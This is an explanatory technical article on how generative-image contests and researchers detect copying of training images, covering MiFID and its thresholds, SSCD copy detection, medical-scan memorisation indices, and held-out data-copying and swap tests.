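The distance from the submitted pictures to the training set can differ from the distance measured the other way. If an entrant submitted 10,000 copies of one training photograph of a beagle, every submitted picture would be at distance 0 from the training set, but most training photographs would be far from any submitted picture. MiFID uses the distance from the submitted pictures to the training set, which measures copying. The reverse distance measures how much of the training set the entry covers.

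### The jump at the threshold

This table uses invented numbers and a threshold of 0.2. The FID of the altered copies stays at 5 for simplicity, although stronger alterations would normally raise it.

| Entry | FID | Memorisation distance | Multiplier | MiFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 20 |
| Plain copies | 5 | 0.05 | 20 | 100 |
| Altered copies | 5 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 26 |
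| Slightly more altered copies | 5 | 0.21 | 1 | 5 |

The penalty works well against plain copies, which drop from first place to last. The last two entries are almost the same, but one loses to the honest model and the other easily beats it, because the multiplier jumps from 1 to $1/\tau$ (5 here) at the threshold. A copier who gets just past the threshold avoids the penalty.

Even below the threshold, a copier with FID $F_c$ beats an honest entry with FID $F_h$ whenever $F_c<s\,F_h$. At a distance of 0.19, a copier needs an FID below 3.8 to beat the honest model in the table. An entry that reproduces the whole reference set has an FID of zero, which stays zero under any multiplier. The Kaggle rules avoided this case on the public leaderboard because 10,000 pictures could not include all 20,579 training images.

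An organiser could remove the jump by using the multiplier $\tau/s$, which equals 1 at the threshold and rises gradually as $s$ falls below it. But the penalty would then be much weaker, and the plain copies in the table would score $5\times4=20$, tying with the honest model.

The jump could also hurt honest entrants, so they had reason to watch the distance too. If the honest model's distance fell from 0.25 to 0.19, its score would rise from 20 to 105. The runner-up, yabea, reports that two standard GAN techniques, spectral normalisation and orthogonal initialisation, helped make the generated dogs less similar to the training images.

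Entrants can find a secret threshold if they can compute the rest of the score themselves, as they could on the public leaderboard. An entrant could submit a set with a known distance and see whether the returned score included a penalty. If the threshold lay in a range 0.14 wide, seven submissions, each halving the range, would locate it to within about 0.001. The private leaderboard was safer because entrants knew neither its network nor its scores.

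### A minority of copies can pass

The memorisation distance is an average, so original images can make up for copies. Let a share $c$ of an entry be copies at distance $d_c$, and the rest original images at distance $d_o$. The entry escapes the penalty if

$$c\,d_c+(1-c)\,d_o\ \ge\ \tau$$

The honest model in the table has a distance of 0.25, and exact copies of training images have a distance of 0. An entrant using that model can therefore, without a penalty, replace up to 20% of the entry with copies, or 2,000 of 10,000 pictures.

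Mixing in a share $c$ of real photographs multiplies the gap between the feature means by $1-c$, and FID uses the square of that gap. With 19% copies, the part of the FID that comes from the means falls to $0.81^2$, or about 66%, of its original value. If the whole FID of 20 came from the means, it would drop to about 13. The entrant could lower the FID further by dropping the generator's worst pictures first.

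Counting copies one by one avoids this problem. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses the rule that Favero and colleagues applied to CIFAR-10, which flags a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than one third of its distance to the second-nearest. The result is the share of generated pictures that are flagged. Adding original pictures lowers this share, but the copies are still counted.

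This rule misses some blends of training photographs. If a picture mixes photograph A with a share $w$ of photograph B, its pixel distances to A and B are in the ratio $w/(1-w)$, which reaches one third at $w=0.25$. A blend therefore passes if B's share is more than a quarter. An altered copy of a training photograph also passes if the training set holds a second, near-identical photograph, because the copy is then about equally close to both.

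### Choosing the network and threshold after the contest

The organisers chose NASNet and the final threshold $\tau$ after entries had closed. They roughly labelled each submission in a subset as copying or not, using what Bai and colleagues call "competition-related clues". They then computed the memorisation distances of these submissions under several candidate networks, picked the network that separated the two groups most clearly, and set $\tau$ at the value that divided them best. Trying a new threshold was quick because the distances did not have to be recomputed.

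Bai and colleagues defend choosing the threshold late because the organisers could adapt it to the submitted entries and dealt with wrong penalties individually. A late choice also keeps the threshold secret, so entrants can't aim just above it, for example at 0.21 when the threshold will be 0.2.

The choice is still open to objection because entrants could not know whether their work complied with a limit that did not exist yet. The organisers also fitted the limit to the same entries they then screened with it, so it probably separated those entries better than it would separate new ones. The rough labels are another weakness, since Bai and colleagues don't describe the clues behind them. If the organisers had marked entries as copies partly because their scores looked suspicious, the labels would have favoured a network whose results matched those suspicions. Honest entries with better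 FIDs also tended to lie closer to the training set, so a badly placed limit would penalise the best honest models first.

An organiser can keep the threshold secret and still fix the method for choosing it in advance, by calculating it on separate data. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) computes its thresholds on one group of known cases and measures false alarms on another. Its detector predicts, before an image is finished, whether a diffusion model is about to copy a training image.

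Before a contest, the organiser could train 39 honest models, measure their memorisation distances, and penalise any entry whose distance is below the second lowest of the 39. If a new honest entry resembles those models, it is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it takes one of the lowest two and is penalised is therefore $2/40$, or 5%. The organiser could publish the rule before the contest and the cutoff distance afterwards. The guarantee would weaken if entrants used kinds of model that the organiser had not tried.

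### The printed memorisation margin

Bai and colleagues say they chose NASNet because it had the largest "memorization margin", which they define for a network $M$ as

$$d(M)=\min_{\tau}\sum_{S_g}\big(s(S_g,S_t)-\tau\big)^2$$

The sum runs over all the labelled submissions. The sum of squared deviations is smallest when $\tau$ is the mean distance, so $d(M)$ is the number of submissions times the variance of their distances. It therefore measures how spread out the distances are. It does not measure how well a network separates copies from honest entries, because the labels do not appear in the formula.

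A small invented example shows how badly the formula can fail. For each network, the table lists distances for two copying entries and two honest ones. The last column is a standard measure of separation, the squared difference between the two group means divided by the sum of the within-group variances.

| Network | Copying entries | Honest entries | Printed margin | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
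| A | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.19, 0.21 | 0.0104 | 50 |
| B | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.09 | 0 |

The printed margin for network B is almost nine times that for network A, even though A separates the groups perfectly and B does not separate them at all.

The formula's threshold, the mean distance of all entries, is also flawed because it can penalise honest entries. Suppose 10 copying entries all have a distance of 0.10 and 90 honest entries are spread evenly from 0.20 to 0.40. Any threshold between 0.10 and 0.20 would separate the two groups without error, but the mean is 0.28, and about 40% of the honest entries fall below it.

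The organisers probably used a more sensible method than the formula they printed. They describe looking for the threshold that "best separates" the two groups, and the network in their histograms does separate them. Anyone who reuses the method should still replace the formula with a measure that includes the labels.

### What the screen caught in 2019

The memorisation distances formed two well-separated peaks under both Inception and NASNet, one for copying entries and one for legitimate ones, with a few of each kind mixed together in between. In Bai and colleagues' histograms, the distances run from about 0.10 to 0.24 under Inception and from about 0.15 to 0.45 under NASNet.

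NASNet's range is about twice as wide, which Bai and colleagues take as evidence that they chose the right network. The wider range is weak evidence by itself, because the gap between the peaks matters only relative to their widths. Doubling every distance would double the range and quadruple the printed margin, but an organiser who also doubled the threshold would get the same screening results.

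The lowest distances are also surprising, since exact copies should be near 0. Perhaps few teams chose plain copies as final entries after seeing the public penalty. The organisers may also have compared the 64-by-64 pictures with the larger original photographs, in which case even an exact copy would differ from its source.

The main practical benefit was a faster review, which Bai and colleagues estimate took about a fifth of the time. The organisers set the threshold so that, in their judgement, the penalty would deal with most copiers ranked below 100, and they concentrated their code review on the top of the table.

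MiFID easily catches plain copies and fully trained lookup models, and Bai and colleagues say that it generally filters out altered copies. Autoencoder reconstructions and slightly degraded copies from a memorisation GAN have a better chance of passing, but Bai and colleagues don't report how many entries of each kind escaped the penalty. The long debate over whether to ban memorisation GANs suggests that the penalty had not pushed them all far down the table, where a ban would have made little difference.

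### MiFID outside a contest

Bai and colleagues call MiFID an efficient profiling tool for competitions and do not recommend it as a general replacement for FID. Competition organisers can adjust the threshold to the entries, hear complaints and read code. Someone reading a MiFID score in a research paper has none of these safeguards, and cannot tell from the score alone how much of it comes from picture quality and how much from the penalty.

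MiFID is nevertheless available off the shelf. Lightning AI's *Memorization-Informed Frechet Inception Distance (MiFID)* documents a function in TorchMetrics, a free software library, that uses Inception features and a default threshold of 0.1. The Inception scale of the 2019 histogram starts at about 0.10, so that default would have penalised few, if any, of the copying entries. The two scales may differ somewhat because of how each program prepares the images, but organisers should still test the default on known copies before relying on it.

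The function also accepts only two groups of images, real and generated, and uses the same real images for both the FID and the distance. If an organiser supplies held-out images as the real group, which is otherwise good practice, the function measures the distance to those images instead of the training set, so copies of training images may pass without a penalty. The organiser should compute the distance to the training set separately.

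### A network trained to recognise copies

Inception and NASNet are classifiers, so they are trained in a way that gives all beagles similar features. Photographs of two different beagles in the same pose can therefore have closer features than a photograph and its heavily cropped copy. To detect copying, an organiser needs features that keep a photograph close to its own altered versions and far from other photographs, even those of the same breed.

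The most widely used network of this kind is SSCD (Self-Supervised Copy Detection). Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) built it at Meta to find re-uploads of banned pictures, and described it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same original image, so two separate photographs of the same dog don't count.

SSCD learns without labels. In each training step, the software takes 4,096 images and makes two altered versions of each. For version $i$ and its partner $j$, training minimises

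$$\ell_{ij}=-\log\frac{e^{s_{ij}/0.05}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{s_{ik}/0.05}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of their features and the sum runs over all the other versions in the batch. For example, suppose the batch held just one unrelated dog besides the partner. If both had a similarity of 0.8 to version $i$, the loss would be $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the unrelated dog's similarity fell to 0.6, the loss would drop to 0.02.

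A second term in the training loss pushes each image away from its nearest unrelated neighbour. As Pizzi and colleagues gave this term more weight, the features became better for detecting copies but worse for classifying images, which is a reason not to rely on a classifier for both tasks.

The alterations used in training include several that Kaggle's copiers made. The software crops, mirrors, blurs, recolours, rotates and compresses the images, and occasionally blends two images or pastes part of one into another. It does not warp them, so an organiser should test for warping separately.

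Pizzi and colleagues tested SSCD on a benchmark with a million reference images and 50,000 query images, 10,000 of them true copies. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is calculated with one similarity cut-off for all queries. SSCD scored 61.5, against 13.1 for SimCLR, the general-purpose network it builds on. SSCD's score rose to 72.5 when the researchers corrected for how ordinary each query looks by subtracting its average similarity to the closest images in an unrelated collection. That correction should help in a dog contest, because a photograph of a golden retriever facing the camera resembles hundreds of others.

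SSCD still makes many errors with a score of 72.5. Pizzi and colleagues warn that it performs poorly when the copied part fills only a small area of a collage, and that it can wrongly flag different photographs of the same scene as copies. They recommend a second, more detailed comparison of the pairs SSCD flags.

SSCD can still find many copies that simpler methods miss. *MONET* (2026), which built a large collection of captioned images, first removed duplicates with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image's coarse pattern of light and dark. SSCD then found another 5.22 million images to remove, with changes such as mirroring, large crops and colour shifts. It also produced false matches among images made from the same template, some with similarity scores above 0.9.

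### Where to set the similarity cut-off

SSCD returns a similarity score, and the organiser has to decide how high the score must be for an image to count as a copy. Researchers have used very different thresholds.

| Study | Images | Similarity that counts as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies cited in the embryo study | Varied photographs | Above 0.6 |
| *Finding DoRI* (2025) | Output of a text-to-image model | Above 0.7 |
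| *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* | Embryos | Above 0.85 |
| *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Above 0.9 |

A pair with a similarity of 0.8 counts as a copy in the first two rows but not in the last two. The thresholds differ partly because of the subject matter. All embryo images look alike, so the embryo researchers found 0.6 too low. They altered real images and recorded the similarities, compared generated images with their closest matches by eye, and chose 0.85.

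The thresholds also depend on the purpose of the screening, because a leaderboard cannot leave out doubtful cases as an experiment can. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet study screened images to get clean examples for an experiment, so it counted only those below 0.5 as new and left out everything between 0.5 and 0.9.

A high cut-off misses partial copies. *Finding DoRI* points out that two images must match in nearly all their parts for their similarity to pass 0.7. An image that reproduces a training photograph with some details changed may fall below that value, so an entrant might escape detection by pasting a new background behind a copied dog.

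### Tests on medical scans

Medical researchers have a stronger reason than contest organisers to find copies, because a copied scan can reveal a patient's data. Brain scans are also hard to screen for copies, because healthy brains look much alike.

In *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues, 2025), three experts labelled 13,170 pairs of real and generated brain scans as different, similar or duplicate. A method based on SSCD found all the duplicates, but only 29% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. A higher cut-off would probably have helped only a little, because a measure of separation that does not depend on the cut-off was close to zero.

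They also tested SSIM, a formula that compares two images patch by patch. It sorted aligned pairs almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 99.98%. When the researchers randomly flipped, rotated and changed the contrast of the scans, the F1 score fell to 30%. Their own network, DeepSSIM, learns to predict the score SSIM would give if the two images were aligned. Its F1 score was about 81% in both tests, so it was less accurate than SSIM on aligned pairs but much more reliable on altered ones. It also took about a minute to do a job that took SSIM almost ten hours.

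Deo and colleagues developed a memorisation index for MRI scans. They extract features at three depths of a network trained on MRI, from fine texture to overall anatomy. At each depth, they find each scan's highest similarity to a training scan. They combine the three values with a geometric mean, which is high only if all three are high. For example, similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while an ordinary average would give 0.63.

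The index then expresses the combined similarity $s$ relative to what is normal for the collection:

$$\mathrm{MI}=\frac{s-\mu_{\text{null}}}{\sigma_{\text{null}}}$$

The researchers get $\mu_{\text{null}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{null}}$ by repeatedly drawing random subsets of the training scans and recording the mean and standard deviation of the similarities between them. This makes the cut-off easier to reuse across subjects, because similar-looking scans raise $\mu_{\text{null}}$ along with $s$. In tests on brain, knee and spine scans, the index varied much less between collections than an older copying score did.

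Deo and colleagues mixed altered copies of training scans with new scans and measured how well the index separated the two. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy has a higher index than a randomly chosen new scan. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Alteration of the copied scan | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 1.000 |
| Light noise | 1.000 |
| Brightness scaled by up to 10% | 1.000 |
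| Rotation by 3 degrees | 0.871 |
| Rotation by 5 degrees | 0.758 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.733 |
| Vertical flip | 0.727 |

An entrant could therefore defeat much of this check by mirroring the pictures, which takes one line of code. The organiser can counter this just as easily by comparing both each generated picture and its mirror image with the training set. The same method works for small rotations but needs more comparisons. Deo and colleagues suggest combining features over several rotations.

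### Degraded copies and large training sets

In *LCMem*, Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025) trained a network to recognise copies of images even when they are badly damaged. They trained one network on clean images, then trained a second to give a damaged image the same features that the first gives the clean original. The network works on the compressed codes that many diffusion models use internally. It is also meant to recognise new pictures of the same person, which is a matter of privacy rather than copying.

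They compared it with 26 other methods on celebrity faces and four collections of medical images. The damage was blur, noise, rotation, JPEG compression, and changes in brightness and contrast, all at the strongest of four levels, which was 30 degrees for rotation and a quality of 10 out of 100 for JPEG. They set each method's cut-off so that it wrongly flagged 5% of new images. The table gives the percentage of damaged copies that four of the methods caught.

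| Images | LCMem | Perceptual hash | SSCD | Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity faces | 88.7 | 67.1 | 97.3 | not given |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 95.6 | 46.8 | 28.4 | not given |
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | 90.9 | 48.3 | 33.5 | not given |
| Skin lesions | 2.6 | 50.8 | 38.3 | not given |
| Chest CT | 70.3 | 71.3 | 45.8 | not given |
| Average | 69.6 | 56.9 | 48.7 | 12.3 |

LCMem has the best average, but it had the advantage of training on images from the same five collections. It fails almost completely on skin lesions, where the simple hash catches half the copies. SSCD does best on faces, the only ordinary photographs in the test. A dog contest is probably more like the faces than the scans, so SSCD may be the better choice there.

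Measured by AUC, most methods look far better. SSCD has an average AUC of 0.996 and Inception 0.903. AUC compares a copy with one random other image, but a screen has to compare each generated picture with the whole training set, and a large training set offers many chances for a false match. Suppose an unrelated pair has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the cut-off. If the comparisons were independent, a new picture compared with 20,579 training photographs would have a false match with probability

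$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\Big)^{20{,}579}\approx 19\%$$

Reducing this to 5% would require a cut-off that only about 1 in 400,000 unrelated pairs exceed. A cut-off that works on a small training set can therefore be much too low for a large one.

Inception's 12.3% seems to conflict with the clear peaks in the Kaggle histograms. The damage was heavier than a copier would normally choose, because it would ruin the FID. The Kaggle screen also averaged over 10,000 pictures, which can reveal a shift too small to see in any single picture.

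Counting flagged pictures gives an organiser some of the same advantage, and it also works when only a minority are copies. A cut-off that flags 5% of new images should flag about 5% of an honest entry's pictures. If 19% of an entry were copies and the detector caught 69.6% of them, it would flag about 17% of the entry. A detector that caught only 12.3% of the copies would flag 6.4%, which might be within the normal variation between honest models.

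Pizzi et al., Deo et al. and Dombrowski et al. all tested edits made directly to an image, such as blur or rotation. Their results don't measure how well the detectors would handle the different traces left by a copier's autoencoder. An organiser can measure this before the contest by training a few autoencoders with codes of different lengths, passing the training images through them, and recording how many of the reconstructions each detector flags.

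## Testing for copying with held-out images

An entry's pictures may be close to the training set because they copy it or because they are good, since a convincing picture of a beagle is close to many real photographs of beagles. A threshold on the distance, as in MiFID, cannot separate the two cases. The organiser can use held-out images to measure how close pictures come to the training set without copying it, because these images look just as real but no entrant could have copied them.

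### The data-copying test

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, based a statistical test on this comparison, using a training set, a generated set and a set of held-out images. The test measures the distance from each generated and held-out image to its nearest training image, then ranks all the distances together from smallest to largest. If the generated images hold most of the low ranks, they lie closer to the training set than unseen real images do.

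With $m$ generated images, $n$ held-out images, and $R$ the sum of the generated images' ranks, the test computes

$$U=R-\frac{m(m+1)}{2},\qquad Z_U=\frac{U-mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

$U$ is the number of pairs of one generated and one held-out image in which the generated image is farther from the training set. Suppose three generated images have distances 2, 4 and 8, and three held-out images have distances 5, 7 and 9. The generated images have ranks 1, 2 and 5, which sum to $R=8$, so $U=8-6=2$. By chance, $U$ would average 4.5 out of nine pairs, and $Z_U$ is about −1.1.

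If generated and held-out images are equally close to the training set, $Z_U$ should approximately follow a standard Gaussian distribution when each group has more than about 20 images. Meehan and colleagues interpret a strongly negative value as a sign of copying and a strongly positive one as a sign of poor generated images, which lie far from any real image.

### Copying hidden by bad pictures

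A model can copy some kinds of picture and generate others badly, and the two errors then cancel in an overall score. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the training images into regions of similar images with k-means, a standard clustering method. They compute $Z_U$ in each region, and their score $C_T$ is the average, weighted by each region's share of the held-out images. For one VAE trained on handwritten digits, $Z_U$ was −8.54 in one region and +3.30 in another.

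More regions give a finer test but need more held-out images. When Meehan and colleagues tested BigGAN on single ImageNet classes, they had only 50 held-out images per class, enough for three regions.

*Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023) showed that the test can still miss blatant copying. The training set was 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents. The artificial generator repeated 20 of these points with a tiny amount of noise for part of its output, and scattered the rest of its output too widely. The table gives the share of copied output and whether each method detected it.

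| Copied share | One region | 5 regions | 10 regions | 20 regions | Bhattacharjee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 20% | no | no | no | no | yes |
| 30% | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| 40% | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Their own method examines each training point separately. It searches around the point for a small ball where the generator's output is far more concentrated than real data would be, by a factor of at least 20 in this experiment. Every generated point inside such a ball counts as a copy.

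The hard part is estimating how much real data belongs in so small a ball. The balls in the experiment could hold at most 0.025% of the real distribution, or about half a point in a sample of 2,000. The method therefore measures the probability in a larger ball and scales it down, assuming that it shrinks as a fixed power of the radius. In a plane, halving the radius quarters the probability. If photographs vary in 20 independent directions, halving the radius divides the probability by about a million, so the estimate depends heavily on getting the number of directions right. The guarantee also requires a number of generated samples that grows with the square of the training set's size, which rules out a fixed upload. The method is a convincing criticism of the older test, but an organiser would struggle to use it on images.

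### Good pictures mistaken for copies

On a leaderboard, falsely detecting copying matters more than missing it, because honest entrants get accused. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) checked for this error in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They computed memorisation metrics for 13 CIFAR-10 models twice, once against the training set and once against test images the models had never seen. A measure of copying should change sharply between the two, but $C_T$ and the authenticity score from *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* hardly changed.

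The authenticity score, used in re-scoring the Hide-and-Seek contest, needs no held-out images. A generated image counts as authentic if it is farther from its nearest training image than that training image is from its own nearest neighbour in the training set. The score is the share of generated images that are authentic.

Stein and colleagues traced the problem with both metrics using a two-dimensional example with five clusters of points. They drew 1,000 training points, 1,000 test points, and 1,000 points from each of several artificial models.

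| Artificial model | $C_T$ | Authentic share |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: fresh points from the true distribution | −0.23 | 41.2% |
| Only the exact centre of each cluster | −16.14 | 20.0% |
| Training points drawn at random | −25.26 | 0.0% |
| Clusters 1.5 times too wide | 7.16 | 46.6% |

$C_T$ wrongly indicates copying for the second model, which produces only five different points and copies none of them from the training set. Training points are densest at the centre of a cluster, so any point generated there is close to a training point. The authenticity score rejects more than half of a perfect model's output. It rejects a point that is closer to its nearest training point than any other training point is, and this is often true of new real data. For points scattered uniformly at random over a plane, it happens about 62% of the time, so a perfect model would score about 38%.

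The authenticity score is more useful with a baseline, which an organiser can get by scoring held-out images as if they were an entry. *Metrics that matter* (2025), a study of medical images, showed that the score responds to copying. Adding training images to the evaluated set significantly lowered the share of images classed as authentic.

Stein and colleagues also found that both metrics work when a whole set of images moves closer to copying, as the autoencoder entries on Kaggle did. They passed training photographs of faces through a 62-layer VAE, kept the encoder's output down to a chosen layer, and sampled the remaining layers at random. The deeper the chosen layer, the closer the output came to the original photograph. The authentic share fell from nearly 100% with no encoding to 20% at layer 41, and $C_T$ turned negative beyond layer 15.

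They tried to repair $C_T$ by reversing the comparison, testing whether training images have closer generated neighbours than held-out images do. The reversed test did not flag the cluster-centre model (−0.86) and still flagged the copier (−16.71), but on CIFAR-10 its scores did not correlate well with the number of copies they had found. They instead recommended searching directly for copies with a calibrated pixel distance, which compares an image's distance to its nearest training image with its distances to the next nearest ones. They admit that this search is labour-intensive and needs tuning. *SolidMark* (2025) adds that the calibrated distance gives false positives on single-colour images.

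### The swap test

In October 2026 a different repair appeared. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, keep the three samples but change what counts as a chance result. Their swap test has four steps:

1. Pool the training and held-out images.
2. Compute a statistic with the true labels, such as the share of generated images whose nearest real image is a training image.
3. Shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" among the real images and compute the statistic again. Repeat this $B$ times.
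4. Count the shuffles that do at least as well as the true labels, and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffles with a statistic at least as high}\}}{1+B}$$

Suppose there are three training images, A, B and C, and three held-out images, D, E and F. Of ten generated images, four are nearest to A, three to B, two to C and one to D, so nine are nearest to a training image. There are 20 ways to label three of the six images "training", and only the true labelling gives a count of nine. A random shuffle of the labels therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of matching that count. If 9 of 199 shuffles matched it, the p-value would be $(1+9)/(1+199)=0.05$.

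Better pictures lie closer to all six photographs, so quality alone does not lower the p-value. It falls only when the generated images resemble the photographs the entrant received more than the held-out ones. If the organiser chose the held-out images at random and the generated set does not depend on which were chosen, $p$ is 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time, for any statistic and any number of images.

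Majhi and Bagchi show the difference with a model that never sees the training set. The real data are points in ten dimensions, with each coordinate drawn from a standard Gaussian. There are 200 training points and 200 held-out points. The model draws 500 points from a Gaussian with its own standard deviation. On average, a held-out point lies 2.14 from its nearest training point.

| Model | Mean distance to the training set | $Z_U$ | Swap test, $p$ |
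|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.7, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation 1.0, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation 1.3, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation 1.0, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The first and last models are almost equally close to the training set, but only the last one copies. The data-copying test nevertheless gives the first model the worse result, because its points cluster towards the middle of the distribution, where every real point is relatively near.

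Image generators often do something similar, trading variety for typical, good-looking pictures. BigGAN has a setting that controls this trade, and Meehan and colleagues found that $C_T$ stayed well below zero until they set variety close to its maximum. They took this as a sign that BigGAN's pictures were too close to the training images. The negative values may instead have come from the crowding in the first row, and a swap test would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

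### Twenty-nine generators

Majhi and Bagchi then compared statistics on 29 small generators trained on CIFAR-10 images (16 diffusion models and 13 GANs or VAEs). They drew 500 pictures from each. A picture counted as a copy if its pixel distance to a training image was less than a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images, which they call the near-duplicate radius. For four generators, at least a fifth of the pictures were copies. Another 24 generators produced at most six copies each, and most of these produced none. They set aside the remaining model, which produced 24 copies, as borderline.

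Every statistic detected all four copiers. The table shows how many of the other 24 each statistic flagged at the 5% level. Held-out images were drawn at random from the same pool wherever unused ones were available.

| Statistic | Judged against | Flagged, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| $Z_U$ | Standard Gaussian, as in the original test | 10 |
| Share of pictures nearest to a training image | Shuffled labels | 7 |
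| $Z_U$ | Shuffled labels | 5 |
| $C_T$ | Shuffled labels | 4 |
| Combined near-duplicate measure | Shuffled labels | 1 |
| Count of near-duplicates | Shuffled labels | 0 |

The count of near-duplicates is the number of generated pictures within the radius of a training image, minus the number within the radius of a held-out image. Majhi and Bagchi recommend the combined measure, which uses topology to add up such counts over every radius up to the limit. It flagged one of 24 cases, about what chance would produce, since a 5% false-positive rate gives an average of 1.2 flags.

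The seven flags for the nearest-neighbour share are not statistical errors, because these generators do depend on their particular training images, even though they reproduce none of them. In the clearest case, a GAN trained on only 50 images, 83.6% of the generated pictures lay nearer to a training image than to a held-out one, yet none was a copy. A contest that bans copying needs a statistic that distinguishes it from this kind of overfitting.

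The count's perfect result deserves some caution, because the researchers defined a copy by the same kind of radius that the count uses. They would have placed a generator that produced heavily altered copies among the 24, and the count would not have flagged it. The comparison shows that the count rarely flags a model that makes no near-exact copies, but it doesn't show that such a model makes no copies at all.

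Limiting the test to near-duplicates also makes it more sensitive. Majhi and Bagchi took 500 pictures from a model that copied nothing and replaced some of them with slightly noisy copies of different training images. Both near-duplicate statistics detected the copying in every trial with only ten copies, while the nearest-neighbour share and $Z_U$ needed about fifty.

So few copies are enough because a random shuffle is unlikely to match the true labels. Suppose an entry copies $k$ different training images and no other real image has a near-duplicate in the entry. A shuffle matches the true labels only if all $k$ copied images receive the label "training" again. With equal numbers of training and held-out images, the chance is about $1/2^k$, which is 3% for five images and 0.1% for ten. The count is therefore not enough to flag an entry that copies only four photographs, however often it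 repeats them, because $1/2^4$ is above the 5% threshold. A search for repeated pictures within the upload would catch that entry, and its lack of variety would give it a poor FID anyway.

### How altered copies escape

An entrant who knows the near-duplicate radius can evade the near-duplicate count by adding just enough noise to put every copy outside that radius. The nearest-neighbour share is harder to evade with noise. Majhi and Bagchi copied 200 training images with noise ranging from 2% to 80% of the typical distance between neighbouring images, and at every noise level all the copies were still nearest to a training image. The near-duplicate radius is 25% of that distance, so the count would miss copies with more noise than that.

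Neither statistic reliably catches mirrored or recoloured copies if the organiser compares pixels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their method, which would not flag a generator that produced black-and-white copies of its colour training photographs.

The swap test is valid for any statistic, so the organiser can choose one that ignores such changes. For example, they can include mirror images of both the training and held-out photographs in the comparison, or measure distances with SSCD, the copy-detection network.

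SSCD features suit the nearest-neighbour share but not the near-duplicate measure. Majhi and Bagchi tested both measures on images that the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion generated from prompts known to trigger copying. With SSCD features, the nearest-neighbour share detected the copying ($p=0.0005$), but the combined near-duplicate measure did not ($p=0.89$). SSCD distances between images are nearly all similar, while pixel distances vary much more, so no SSCD radius cleanly separates near-duplicates from the rest.

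The choice of feature network can even reverse the test's result. In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*, Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on 50,000 rendered pictures of objects and computed $Z_U$ with two networks. DINOv2 gave +8.58, which suggests no copying, and SSCD gave −8.71, which suggests a lot. Part of the gap may come from the unreliable scale of $Z_U$, since in Majhi and Bagchi's comparison its average under shuffled labels ran from −10.8 for some generators to +14.8 for another. But the networks also respond to different aspects of an image, and SSCD's training makes it better suited to detecting copying.

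The safest way to choose the features is to test them on known copies. For 3D shapes, Pu and colleagues compared seven distance measures on 133 generated objects, checking by eye whether each measure had found the right training object. An older method based on silhouettes beat all the modern networks. They also compare $Z_U$ only between models with similar quality on held-out data, because low-quality outputs can hide copying by raising the distances.

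### Preparing the test before a contest

An organiser has to prepare for the swap test before releasing any images, because its guarantee depends on how the two groups were formed.

1. **Remove near-duplicates, then split at random.** If two almost identical photographs of one dog end up on opposite sides, a copy of either counts for both groups. Photographs collected later or from another website are not a random split, and a model could prefer the training set merely because its style differs.
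2. **Keep the held-out part secret.** An entrant who finds those photographs can copy from both parts equally, and the test will then see no preference. Photographs from a public collection such as ImageNet are a risk unless the programs run in a closed sandbox.
3. **Fix the features, statistics and radius in advance.** Majhi and Bagchi varied the radius from 15% to 50% of the typical distance between neighbours on six borderline generators, and the count changed its verdict on three. At the smallest radius it missed a real copier, and at the largest it flagged two models that did not copy. The organiser should compute the radius from the pooled photographs without using the labels.
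4. **Run two tests on each entry.** A significant count of near-duplicates in pixels is strong evidence of copying. A significant nearest-neighbour share under SSCD could mean altered copies or ordinary overfitting, so it is a reason to read the code and not a reason to disqualify.
5. **Allow for the number of entries.** If all 924 Kaggle teams had been honest, a 5% limit could have flagged about 46 of them. Dividing the limit by 924 gives about 0.00005 per team, which needs at least 18,479 shuffles. The shuffles are cheap because the distances never change.

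The organiser must also decide how many photographs to hold back. Majhi and Bagchi use equal groups, but the argument also holds for unequal ones if every shuffle keeps their sizes. If the organiser holds back a share $h$, the chance that $k$ copied images all receive the label "training" is about $(1-h)^k$. The table gives the number of different photographs an entry must copy before the count becomes significant, assuming the entry contains no other near-duplicates.

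| Share held back | One entry, limit 0.05 | 924 entries, limit 0.00005 each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 15 |
| 25% | 11 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 94 |

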